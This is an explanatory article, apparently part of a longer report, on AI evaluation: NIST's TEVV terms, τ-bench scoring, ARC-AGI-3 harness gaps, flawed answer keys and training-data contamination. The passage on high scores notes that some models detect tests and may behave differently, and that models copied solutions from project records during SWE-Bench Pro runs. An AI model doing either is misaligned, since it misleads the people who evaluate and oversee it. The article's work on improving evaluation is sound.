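# Testing and validating AI systems for reliability and robustness

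## What do testing, evaluation, verification and validation mean?

Developers, buyers and regulators examine AI systems to find out whether they behave as intended. Engineers call this work testing, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV. It includes scoring a language model on a fixed list of questions and asking hospital staff whether a tool that reads scans helps them. The four words are close to synonyms in everyday speech but have separate meanings in engineering standards, so a supplier can truthfully report that a system passed verification even though the customer finds it useless.

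In the United States, the main official attempt to define these terms for AI comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that works on measurement methods and technical standards. NIST's *Outline* (2025), released on 29 July, sketches a future standard on TEVV and takes its definitions from existing International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards where possible.

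Evaluation is the general term. An evaluation determines whether, or how far, something meets a set of criteria. The evaluators must write down the criteria and the method. The result may be a number or a description. A company that compares several vendors' products before buying one is carrying out an evaluation.

Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Verification checks a system against its specification, the written requirements that its builders worked from. Validation checks it against the needs of a particular intended use. NIST points out that validation, unlike verification, therefore requires the evaluator to know who will use the system, in what setting and for what purpose.

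Testing is one of many methods of evaluation. NIST uses the word only for a strictly specified, repeatable procedure that measures one or more characteristics. Counting how many inputs from a fixed dataset get the accepted answer is a test, and so is sending a system many queries at once to measure its performance under load. Interviews with users can be part of an evaluation but are not tests in this sense.

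### An invoice reader

Suppose a building firm receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month and hires a software company to build a system that reads each invoice and copies the supplier's name, the date and the total into the firm's accounts. The two companies agree on a specification that requires the system to enter the right total for at least 98% of a set of 1,000 scanned invoices.

The software company runs the system on the 1,000 scans and compares each total with the one a clerk typed in beforehand. The system gets 985 right and passes. This is a test because anyone with the same scans and scoring rule could repeat it, and its purpose is verification.

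Then the firm tries the system on the invoices it receives. Only 70% are clean scans. The other 30% are photographs that site managers take with their phones, and on these the system gets 80% of the totals right. Out of 10,000 invoices, the firm should now expect about 105 wrong totals among the scans and 600 among the photographs. That makes 705 a month, compared with 150 based on the verification result. If the accounts department has time to correct only 300, the system fails validation. The verification was done correctly, but the specification left out the photographs.

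A higher score on the same test would not always help. Some suppliers print a total and, below it, the smaller amount still owed after a deposit. A system that copied every printed total correctly would meet the specification but cause the firm to overpay. Conversely, a system that scores 97% fails verification but may suit a firm whose clerks check every payment anyway.

The firm could learn more by methods other than testing. For example, it might interview the clerks and find that correcting a wrong entry takes them longer than typing the invoice from scratch, which counting correct totals would not have revealed.

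Not everyone uses the words this way. The American College of Radiology pointed out in *ACR Comments to NIST on Proposed AI Standard* (2025) that regulators and others in health care may write "validation" where NIST would write "evaluation". Machine-learning developers also use "validation set" to mean data they hold back from training and use to tune a model. So when a supplier describes a product as validated, the buyer still has to find out what the supplier compared with what.

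### Models and systems

A model is the trained network by itself. In the invoice case, it might be a network that takes an image and produces text. The system is the model together with its instructions, its tools, the surrounding software and the people who use it. The building firm's system might include a rule that rejects any total that doesn't match the sum of the line items, and a screen where a clerk approves large payments. If the software company removes the rule, more wrong totals will reach the accounts, even though the model hasn't changed.

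NIST's outline uses the words "model" and "system" without defining them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry-supported non-profit concerned with advanced general-purpose AI, raised this in its public comments. It argued that deployed systems usually add safeguards to the underlying model, so they often behave differently from the model and need different evaluation. Some risks also depend on context, so evaluators can assess them meaningfully only in the finished application.

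The criticism is fair, because the outline itself relies on the distinction between a model and a system. In one of NIST's examples, an organisation sets out to evaluate the security of a system but examines only the model. Its findings would not reflect the system's security, since they would leave out the infrastructure around the model. Yet NIST's list of terms to define includes neither "model" nor "system". This omission matters most to companies that buy access to someone else's model and build a product on it. They need to know which of the developer's results also apply to their product, and the outline gives them little help with that.

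### Accuracy, reliability and robustness

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right on a given set of inputs. The invoice system's 98.5% is its accuracy on those 1,000 scans.

Reliability is how dependably a system performs its intended function over repeated use under stated conditions. Two systems might each enter the totals from 100 invoices with 95% accuracy. The first misreads the same five invoices on every run, all from a supplier with an odd layout, while the second misreads a different five each time. The firm can send that supplier's invoices to a clerk and trust the first system with the rest, but it cannot fully trust any single entry from the second. Consistency, which means getting the same outcome when the same task runs again, is only part of reliability, because a system that misread every invoice in the same way would be perfectly consistent but unreliable.

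Robustness means maintaining performance when inputs, tools or surroundings change. The drop from 98.5% on scans to 80% on phone photographs is a failure of robustness. A system can be reliable without being robust if it works dependably on clean scans but badly on everything else. It can also be robust but inaccurate, for example if it scores 70% on scans, photographs and faxes alike.

Accuracy is the easiest of these to compute, and organisations often measure nothing else. TechNet (2025), a trade network of technology executives, told NIST that accuracy alone is an incomplete measure because it misses robustness, among other things. TechNet asked for a shared library of mathematically defined metrics, since calling a model "robust" means little without saying how robustness is measured.

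NIST's outline also lists "reliability" among its terms, but there it refers to whether an evaluation method gives the same result when repeated, not to the AI system itself. "Repeatability of the measurement" is a less confusing name. The two kinds of reliability are easy to mix up in practice because a noisy test can make a consistent system look erratic.

### Why AI is harder to test than ordinary software

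Software engineers have decades of practice in finding faults in ordinary programs, but much of that practice relies on properties that AI systems lack.

A programmer who writes an invoice reader by hand writes rules, such as "find the word 'Total' and take the number to its right". When the program goes wrong, a colleague can read the rule and see why. A machine-learning developer instead writes a training procedure, which derives the behaviour from example data and stores it in a large collection of numerical weights, none of which is the rule for totals. NIST observes that this complexity makes individual outputs hard to explain or trace. Reading the training data rarely solves this, because the data may be unavailable or too extensive to review, and the examples can interact in ways that are hard to reason about.

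Outputs can also vary between runs. A conventional program normally produces the same output when given the same input in the same state, so one test is enough for that input. A language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software around it usually picks among the likely fragments partly at random. A model asked to total the same invoice twice may therefore give the right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts public AI models, asked NIST to draw this contrast with traditional software testing more clearly. The contrast is weaker for older kinds of machine learning. A trained image classifier normally returns the same scores for the same picture, so its testers mostly face the other difficulties.

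Testers cannot list every input an AI system might receive. The same is true of most ordinary software, but there they can sort inputs into classes that the code handles alike and try a few from each. With a learned model, they cannot be sure which inputs it handles alike. A coffee stain on an invoice might affect the output even if a change of currency does not. The number of combinations also grows quickly, which NIST describes as a combinatorial explosion. If invoices vary in ten respects, such as language, layout and lighting, and each has only five possibilities, there are 5<sup>10</sup>, or 9,765,625, kinds of invoice, and evaluators have limited time and money to test them.

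How hard it is to write requirements depends on the system. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a classifier that looks for pneumonia in X-rays. Writing requirements for it is relatively straightforward because its inputs and outputs are tightly constrained and people understand its risks well. A general-purpose assistant, however, accepts almost any request, and its developers cannot fully specify beforehand what it will be able to do, let alone everything that could go wrong.

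Engineers usually manage a large program by testing each part alone and then testing how the parts work together. NIST expects this approach to be difficult to apply to many AI systems, at least without adaptation. Suppose one component of the invoice reader turns the image into text and a language model then picks the total out of the text. An update to the text component moves some line breaks but leaves the text correct, and the language model begins to pick the subtotal instead. Each part would still pass its own tests. In real products, different companies often supply the parts, which makes such faults harder to trace. The model's developer understands the model but may never learn how customers use it, while customers know how they use it but may not understand how it works.

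### What evaluation can establish

Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every permitted input, is not generally achievable for large models. Verification in the broader TEVV sense remains possible, but the evidence for it usually comes from samples. A score of 985 out of 1,000 supports an estimate of the error rate on similar scans, but it doesn't guarantee that the system will handle the next invoice correctly. NIST warns that many findings about AI systems will be only probabilistic, and it wants evaluators to make this clear when they report results. It says some characteristics of systems based on large language models are likely impossible to establish with complete certainty. Results also go out of date because a system's surroundings change and some systems continue to learn in use.

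Some goals, such as NIST's example of user satisfaction, are hard to turn into a test. An evaluator can break user satisfaction down into metrics that software computes automatically, or treat it as a whole and survey the users. Narrower concepts tend to give more repeatable results, but they can leave out much of what the evaluator wanted to know. NIST acknowledges that TEVV methods may never fully answer heavily debated questions, including some about ethical behaviour.

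Commenters also disputed how much the four terms cover. Hugging Face argued that TEVV is only one approach to evaluation, alongside others such as benchmarking and exploratory testing. This is partly a disagreement about terminology, since NIST defines evaluation broadly enough to include most of what Hugging Face lists. TechNet made a more substantive distinction between confirming that a system meets its stated requirements and searching for flaws that nobody has yet identified. NIST defines both verification and validation as checks against requirements, so an organisation could complete both without searching for such flaws.

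### The standing of NIST's draft

The outline is part of a pilot project in which NIST writes "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it revises after public comment and then submits to the bodies that write voluntary standards. The outline itself is not a standard and is not binding. NIST plans to send the TEVV text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The subcommittee would then have to adopt the text as a project, and NIST expects to have no more influence over the result than a typical contributor.

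That stage still looks some way off. Comments on the outline closed on 12 September 2025, and no full draft seems to have appeared by late November 2026. NIST's project page, updated on 30 July 2026, listed only a draft outline for TEVV, with submission to a standards body to follow further rounds of drafting. The project's first zero draft, on documentation, came out in July 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). Work on TEVV continues. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* describe a task group for the draft, and the consortium's activities were due to resume in August 2026. That month NIST also invited comments on a separate framework for planning evaluations, in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

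In November 2025, ISO and IEC also published a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (ISO, 2025), which applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI and bases the choice of test methods on each system's risks. Another part, on verification and validation analysis, was still a draft in January 2026, according to *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), an overview from the certification company SGS. NIST intends its framework to fit with these documents, but their terms may need to be reconciled first. The American College of Radiology noted that the outline does not reconcile its terms with ISO 22989, the existing international standard on AI terminology.

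## How does a public benchmark work?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. When its makers publish the tasks or let outsiders submit systems for scoring, people can compare systems without designing their own test. The final percentage, which is all most readers see, depends on the tasks, the instructions, the software around the model, the limits on each run, the scorer and the method of averaging.

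*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) makes these parts easy to see. It uses a simulated customer-service desk to test agents, systems in which a model takes several steps and acts through tools. The models tested in the paper are long out of date, but researchers still use the design. *T1-Bench* (2026) applies it to a range of service industries. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, in which the simulated customer can also use tools, as a caller to technical support might.

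### One customer, from request to score

τ-bench simulates a shop and an airline. The shop has a database of 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the benchmark sets 115 tasks there. Each task contains an instruction for the customer, whom a second language model plays, and a hidden record of the changes that the agent should make to the database.

In one task, the customer is Mei Davis. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. In the instruction, she is also in debt, sad and very brief.

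The agent starts without any of this information. Its instructions are the shop's written policy, and it has 15 tools. Seven of them change the database, and the others look up records, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a human. The scaffold, the software around the model, runs a loop. At each turn the model either writes to the customer or calls a tool. The scaffold delivers the message or runs the tool, adds the reply to the conversation and gives the model another turn.

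In a successful run, the agent might ask for Davis's name and postcode, find her order and look up the prices of other beds and chairs. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose. The agent tells her that the return would refund her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. She picks the return and confirms it, and the agent calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card. The model playing Davis then ends the conversation.

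Yao and colleagues allowed the agent at most 30 actions per task, counting both messages and tool calls. Other benchmarks limit time, money or tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

A program then computes the score, or reward, for the run:

*r* = *r*<sub>action</sub> × *r*<sub>output</sub>

The first factor is 1 if the final database exactly matches the expected one, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information, here the figures 54.04 and 41.64, and 0 otherwise. The rule multiplies the two, so there is no partial credit. An agent that returns the bottle but never mentions the $41.64 scores 0, as does one that returns the wrong item.

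This kind of scoring is fast and needs no human judge, but it works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. If Davis's instruction did not specify how she wanted her refund, two good agents could leave the database in different states. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every shop task more than 40 times with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and re-examined the tasks it rarely or never solved. This scoring still does not catch some mistakes. For example, an agent would score 1 even if it broke the shop's policy by returning the bottle without asking Davis to confirm.

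For the main results, the researchers ran each task at least three times and averaged the scores. The best model they tested, GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of runs at the shop and 35.2% at the airline. They reported an overall average of 48.2%, which gives the two settings equal weight. The airline has fewer tasks, only 50, so weighting every task equally would raise the average to 53.3%. Either average is defensible, but a reader comparing two reports needs to know which one each uses. The paper also gives a stricter figure, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of several runs of the same task.

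### The same model in a different setup

Changes to the setup affected these scores even when the model stayed the same. When Yao and colleagues removed the written policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Its shop score fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, probably because the shop's rules are close to common sense. The shop score is therefore weak evidence that the model follows written rules. The leading models also did better when they made tool calls in the structured format built into their programming interfaces than when they had to write each call out as plain text.

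A much larger effect appeared in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games. The player receives no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with human testers.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored badly on the benchmark. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to reinterpret the game each time from brief notes and a record of its moves. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, using what it calls compaction, summarised old messages instead of deleting them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about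 a sixth as many tokens.

The benchmark's organisers then began to publish results for both kinds of scaffold, which they call harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives these scores for the next OpenAI model. The last column is the difference between them:

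| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The headline comparison uses the best result for each harness, 62.7% for the Standard harness and 99.9% for the Provider Adapter. When both are set to "high" reasoning effort, the gap is wider, 54.8% against 99.9%. Reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts, made a big difference under the Standard harness and hardly any with the Provider Adapter. More effort did not always cost more. The "max" runs were the cheapest, at about $26,000 under the Standard harness and $17,000 with the Provider Adapter, and the "none" runs were the most expensive, at about $50,000 and $23,000.

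The pattern continued in November with GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores by model, lists it at 100% but omits the harness used. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the organisers as reporting 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

A missing label like this can mislead. The same table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, which looks like a gain of 92 points in two months. But the July score came from the official harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the September score matches the Provider Adapter result. Under the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, which is still a very large gain of about 55 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not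 the model* reported that OpenAI used the 99.9% to declare the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The benchmark's organisers called the result a major milestone but did not claim that the model was AGI.

People disagree about which setup is fairer. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings it uses in its own products, since those best match real use. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a like-for-like comparison between companies, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. A company choosing a model for its own product will probably learn more from the Provider Adapter if it plans to use the same features. The Standard harness is better suited to researchers comparing models, though a shared interface can still favour some models over others. The Decoder reported that part of the July dispute was about whether the organisers had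 tested through an older style of interface that lacked useful features.

ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a setup where it could write and execute code, and the model built maze solvers and other small programs. The human testers had no such tools, so the organisers treat the results from this setup as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

### What benchmarks do well

Benchmarks are popular partly because they make comparison cheap. In 2024, one τ-bench shop task cost $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer, so all 115 tasks would cost about $70. The paper's figure is around $200 for one pass, which would fit three passes better. No one has to hire customers or read the conversations to get a score. But long agent runs can cost far more, as in the ARC-AGI-3 bills, and building a benchmark takes skilled work.

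A common set of tasks also lets people outside a laboratory understand its scores. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of MNIST, an old collection of handwritten digits. When one team reported 95% accuracy on it and another 98%, other researchers knew what the numbers meant because both teams had used the same data. *BetterBench* (2024) notes that developers routinely publish benchmark results when they release a model, and that governments have built benchmarks into their testing programmes.

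A company that already runs an AI system can use a benchmark to catch regressions, which are cases where an update makes something worse. The company reruns the same tasks after each change and looks for a drop in the score. In the experiment with the missing policy, the airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, a drop that would be hard to overlook if an update accidentally deleted the policy. The shop score fell by only 4.4 points, or about five tasks out of 115, which someone could easily mistake for chance.

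The failed runs are often more informative than the score because they show what went wrong, and different mistakes need different fixes. Yao and colleagues read 36 runs in which GPT-4o failed through its own mistakes. In just over half, it entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it made the wrong kind of decision, such as exchanging one item when the policy required it to collect all the items first. In most of the rest, it completed only part of the request.

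Benchmarks can also give researchers in different places a common goal. ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, consists of puzzles that members of the public can solve without training, and its makers checked that at least two people had solved each one. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the 2025 competition based on this benchmark attracted 1,455 teams, 15,154 entries and 90 papers.

### NIST's draft guidance

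Many of the choices in a benchmark run have no agreed standard. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices in this area "are only beginning to emerge". On 30 January 2026, NIST's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary guide to automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. Comments closed on 31 March, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

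The draft has nine numbered practices in three stages. Suppose a shop wants to use τ-bench to decide whether an agent can handle its returns. In the first stage, the shop would write down what it wants to measure and what the result is for (practice 1.1), then select a benchmark that fits (1.2). τ-bench would measure the handling of returns fairly directly but would be only a rough proxy for customer satisfaction.

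The second stage begins with the protocol (2.1), meaning the instructions, scaffold, limits and scoring. The shop would then write the code (2.2, judging by a later international guide that follows the same order), run the evaluation and track its results (2.3), and debug it (2.4). Debugging matters because some failures come from errors in the test itself. Of the 40 failed GPT-4o runs that Yao and colleagues first examined, four came from typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions.

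In the third stage, the shop would analyse the results statistically and state their uncertainty (3.1), share the details and data (3.2), and qualify its claims (3.3). For example, it could say that the agent completed a certain share of τ-bench's tasks under the stated setup, but not that the agent would satisfy the same share of real customers.

Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft considers automated benchmarks most suitable for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They are less effective for subjective or changing tasks and for evaluations that involve people. Davis's return suits an automated benchmark well because a program can check the database, but whether a sad customer felt well treated is subjective. The draft also identifies whether to allow internet access as an important choice, because an agent that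 can search the web may find the answers there.

The draft's principles for designing a protocol include comparability between models and external validity, meaning that results carry over to real use. The ARC-AGI-3 dispute shows how these can conflict. The Standard harness makes models easier to compare, while OpenAI's preferred settings better reflect how its own customers use its models. An evaluator has to decide which matters more for the purpose of the test, or report results from both setups, as the benchmark's organisers did.

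Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) welcomes the three-stage structure but objects that the draft focuses on what models can do and gives too little attention to how reliably they do it. For example, the draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

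### An international version

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued a related guide, *Best Practice*, on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Its guide builds openly on the NIST draft and keeps much of the order of the draft's first two stages. NIST (2026) reported that CAISI had hosted the network's members in San Diego in December 2025, and that the preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work.

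The international guide is for third-party evaluators, who test models they did not build. It gives more space to elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do, for instance by adjusting prompts that it misunderstands. On comparability, the guide says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. On that view, the Provider Adapter results are legitimate evidence about capability.

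The guide also warns that automation can lead evaluators to favour whatever a machine can easily score. It therefore advises them to check automatic grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

But its scope is narrower than the NIST draft's. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, and it refers readers who want to test agents to other documents, including the NIST draft. So evaluators using a benchmark like τ-bench still have to rely partly on guidance that NIST has not finalised.

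### What civil-society groups found missing

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations sent CAISI a joint *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NFHA had applied the draft to language models that recommended houses to potential buyers, checking for racial bias and for steering, which means directing buyers towards or away from neighbourhoods because of their race. It concluded that the most important decisions come in the first stage, when evaluators choose what to measure. An evaluation could follow the rest of the guidance well and still miss discrimination if nobody had made detecting it an objective.

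The groups asked for explicit tests of whether a system treats people differently because of a protected characteristic, and whether its results disadvantage some groups of people more than others. They also wanted benchmarks for fields such as housing, lending and employment, monitoring after release, and advice on what to do when an evaluation uncovers harm. NFHA argued for human review because its staff had found invented content and faulty prompts in the raw data that the automatic scoring had missed. It also pointed out that an evaluation that uses a model judge, a language model that grades the answers, can stop working when the provider withdraws the judge.

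Some of these requests go beyond a guide to automated benchmarks, because benchmarks cannot replace monitoring or decide on remedies. The request for discrimination tests is harder to set aside because it concerns the choice of objectives, which the draft covers. A shop's average score on τ-bench would not show whether the agent refused returns more often to customers with certain names. To check, the shop would have to run the same request under different names and compare the outcomes.

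## Why can a high benchmark score fail to predict behaviour in use?

An agent with a high τ-bench score may still handle a shop's real customers badly. The benchmark may measure something other than what the shop needs, or its answer key may be wrong. The model's training data may have included the answers, or the developer may have tried many versions and published only the best result. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. Changing the scaffold can further widen the gap between the score and performance in use, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

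### Measuring something else

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A benchmark of "reasoning", for instance, may consist of school maths word problems. Solving them takes reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, so a wrong answer could come from a weakness in any of the three. A high score is good evidence that a model can solve such problems, but much weaker evidence that it can reason about an insurance contract.

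*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from papers presented at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, using assessments by 29 experts. About 78% of the benchmarks had a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53% had any evidence of construct validity, meaning that they measured what they were meant to measure.

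The choice of tasks can mislead even when the definition is clear. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a maths exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that people can handle on paper. A model could do well on it and still go wrong with larger numbers.

The review shows that weak practice is common, but not how much it distorts any particular score. Some of the judgements were also difficult. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for benchmark makers, which includes testing separately whether a model can produce the required answer format, so that formatting mistakes aren't counted as reasoning failures.

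METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, directly measured the gap between benchmark scores and real usefulness. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and writes a fix. Hidden tests check whether the fix works. But in a real project, a maintainer also reads the change before accepting it, and may reject it for reasons the tests don't cover.

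For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know which fixes were AI-written. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, and 34% as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated scorer. Some of the rejected fixes were only untidy, but others broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

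The models had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise a change after comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections, so METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better. Still, anyone who took a score of 60% to mean that a model resolves 60% of real problems would have been far off.

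### Wrong answer keys and faulty scorers

A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench with the airline's written policy and listed errors in the expected actions for 24 of them. In one, a customer complains about a delayed flight but doesn't want to change or cancel the booking. The policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, but the answer key required the agent to send a $150 certificate. An agent could pass this task only by breaking the policy.

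Many of the customers' instructions were also too vague. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" despite having two on file, when the scorer accepted only one of them. Cuadron and colleagues corrected the answers, clarified the instructions and ran three models on both versions, with three runs each:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
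| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place on the original tasks to first on the corrected ones. A company that used the original scores to choose between the three models would have ruled out the one that did best after the corrections.

Some of the 24 corrections matter more than others. One only removes needless flight searches from the expected actions, which could hardly affect a score that depends on the final state of the database. But a second team reached a similar count before it knew of the first team's work. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks by reading the records of what 13 models had done. Model judges flagged suspicious cases, and the researchers checked each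 task by hand. Without those 25 tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five runs rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply an average of only 1.6% on the flawed tasks.

Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, so their method was better at finding errors that lower scores than errors that raise them. Several audits have looked for errors that raise scores. One of them, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), reports that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. This can happen when the agent should refuse a request, because the database should then stay unchanged, as it also does if the agent does nothing. According to *Veritas* (2026), the problem persists in the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, where the scorer gives a correct run and doing nothing the same score on 24 airline tasks.

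Wrong answers in a benchmark's answer key can also hide a model's real mistakes. Suppose the clerk who typed in the totals for the 1,000 test invoices got ten of them wrong. The software company might then dismiss all 15 of its system's apparent errors as the clerk's, including five that were real. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, revised examples from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove wrong and ambiguous answers. The leading models of the time still failed some of the remaining problems, including primary-school maths questions.

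Careful screening in advance can still leave many flawed tasks in a benchmark. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, and kept 500. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. OpenAI then had at least six engineers audit each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 59.4% of them had serious flaws. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark even if the other 362 have none.

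The most common flaw was a test that required details missing from the task description. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working fix that used any other name would fail.

Some benchmark makers now revise their tasks after release. Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, included many corrections from people outside the company in a new version, τ³-Bench. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, includes revisions to 28 tasks. In 16 of them, the instructions did not match the tests.

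When a task's instructions and tests disagree, either can be changed. In a rival clean-up, the Chinese AI company Z.ai usually rewrote the instructions to state what the tests check. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) argues that this gives away part of the solution, and that relaxing the tests to accept any correct answer is better. After either change, new scores can't be compared with old ones.

Benchmark errors also survive several rounds of repair. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a τ²-bench task in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of the others. The agent correctly adds $402 and $306 to get $708, but it fails the task because the answer key lists $1,628, which includes the cancelled reservations.

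### Answers the model has already seen

A model that had seen the original fix could reproduce the function name "get_annotation". Badly written tests can therefore favour models that have already seen the answers. This earlier exposure is called contamination, and it usually happens through training data. Developers train models on enormous amounts of public text and code, and the projects used in SWE-bench Verified are public, along with their fixes.

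OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task required an option called "edit_only" that its description didn't mention. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the software had gained such an option around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to get each model to reproduce what it had memorised. Other models judged how much memorised material appeared in the replies and whether GPT-5 had revealed too much itself. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

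The experiment shows that contamination happened at three companies. It doesn't show how much contamination raised any score, because OpenAI gives no count of affected tasks and no comparison with a clean set. The company's statement that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it is plausible, but this evidence doesn't establish it. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which its checks had found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

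OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro within the year, and estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated review followed by human judgement identified 200 broken tasks out of 731, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, which leaves only about 144 failures, so even on the lower count the top model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

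Models can also find answers during a test. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Removing those records from the test environment would stop this copying, but it would not affect what a model had learned in training.

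### Keeping the test data secret

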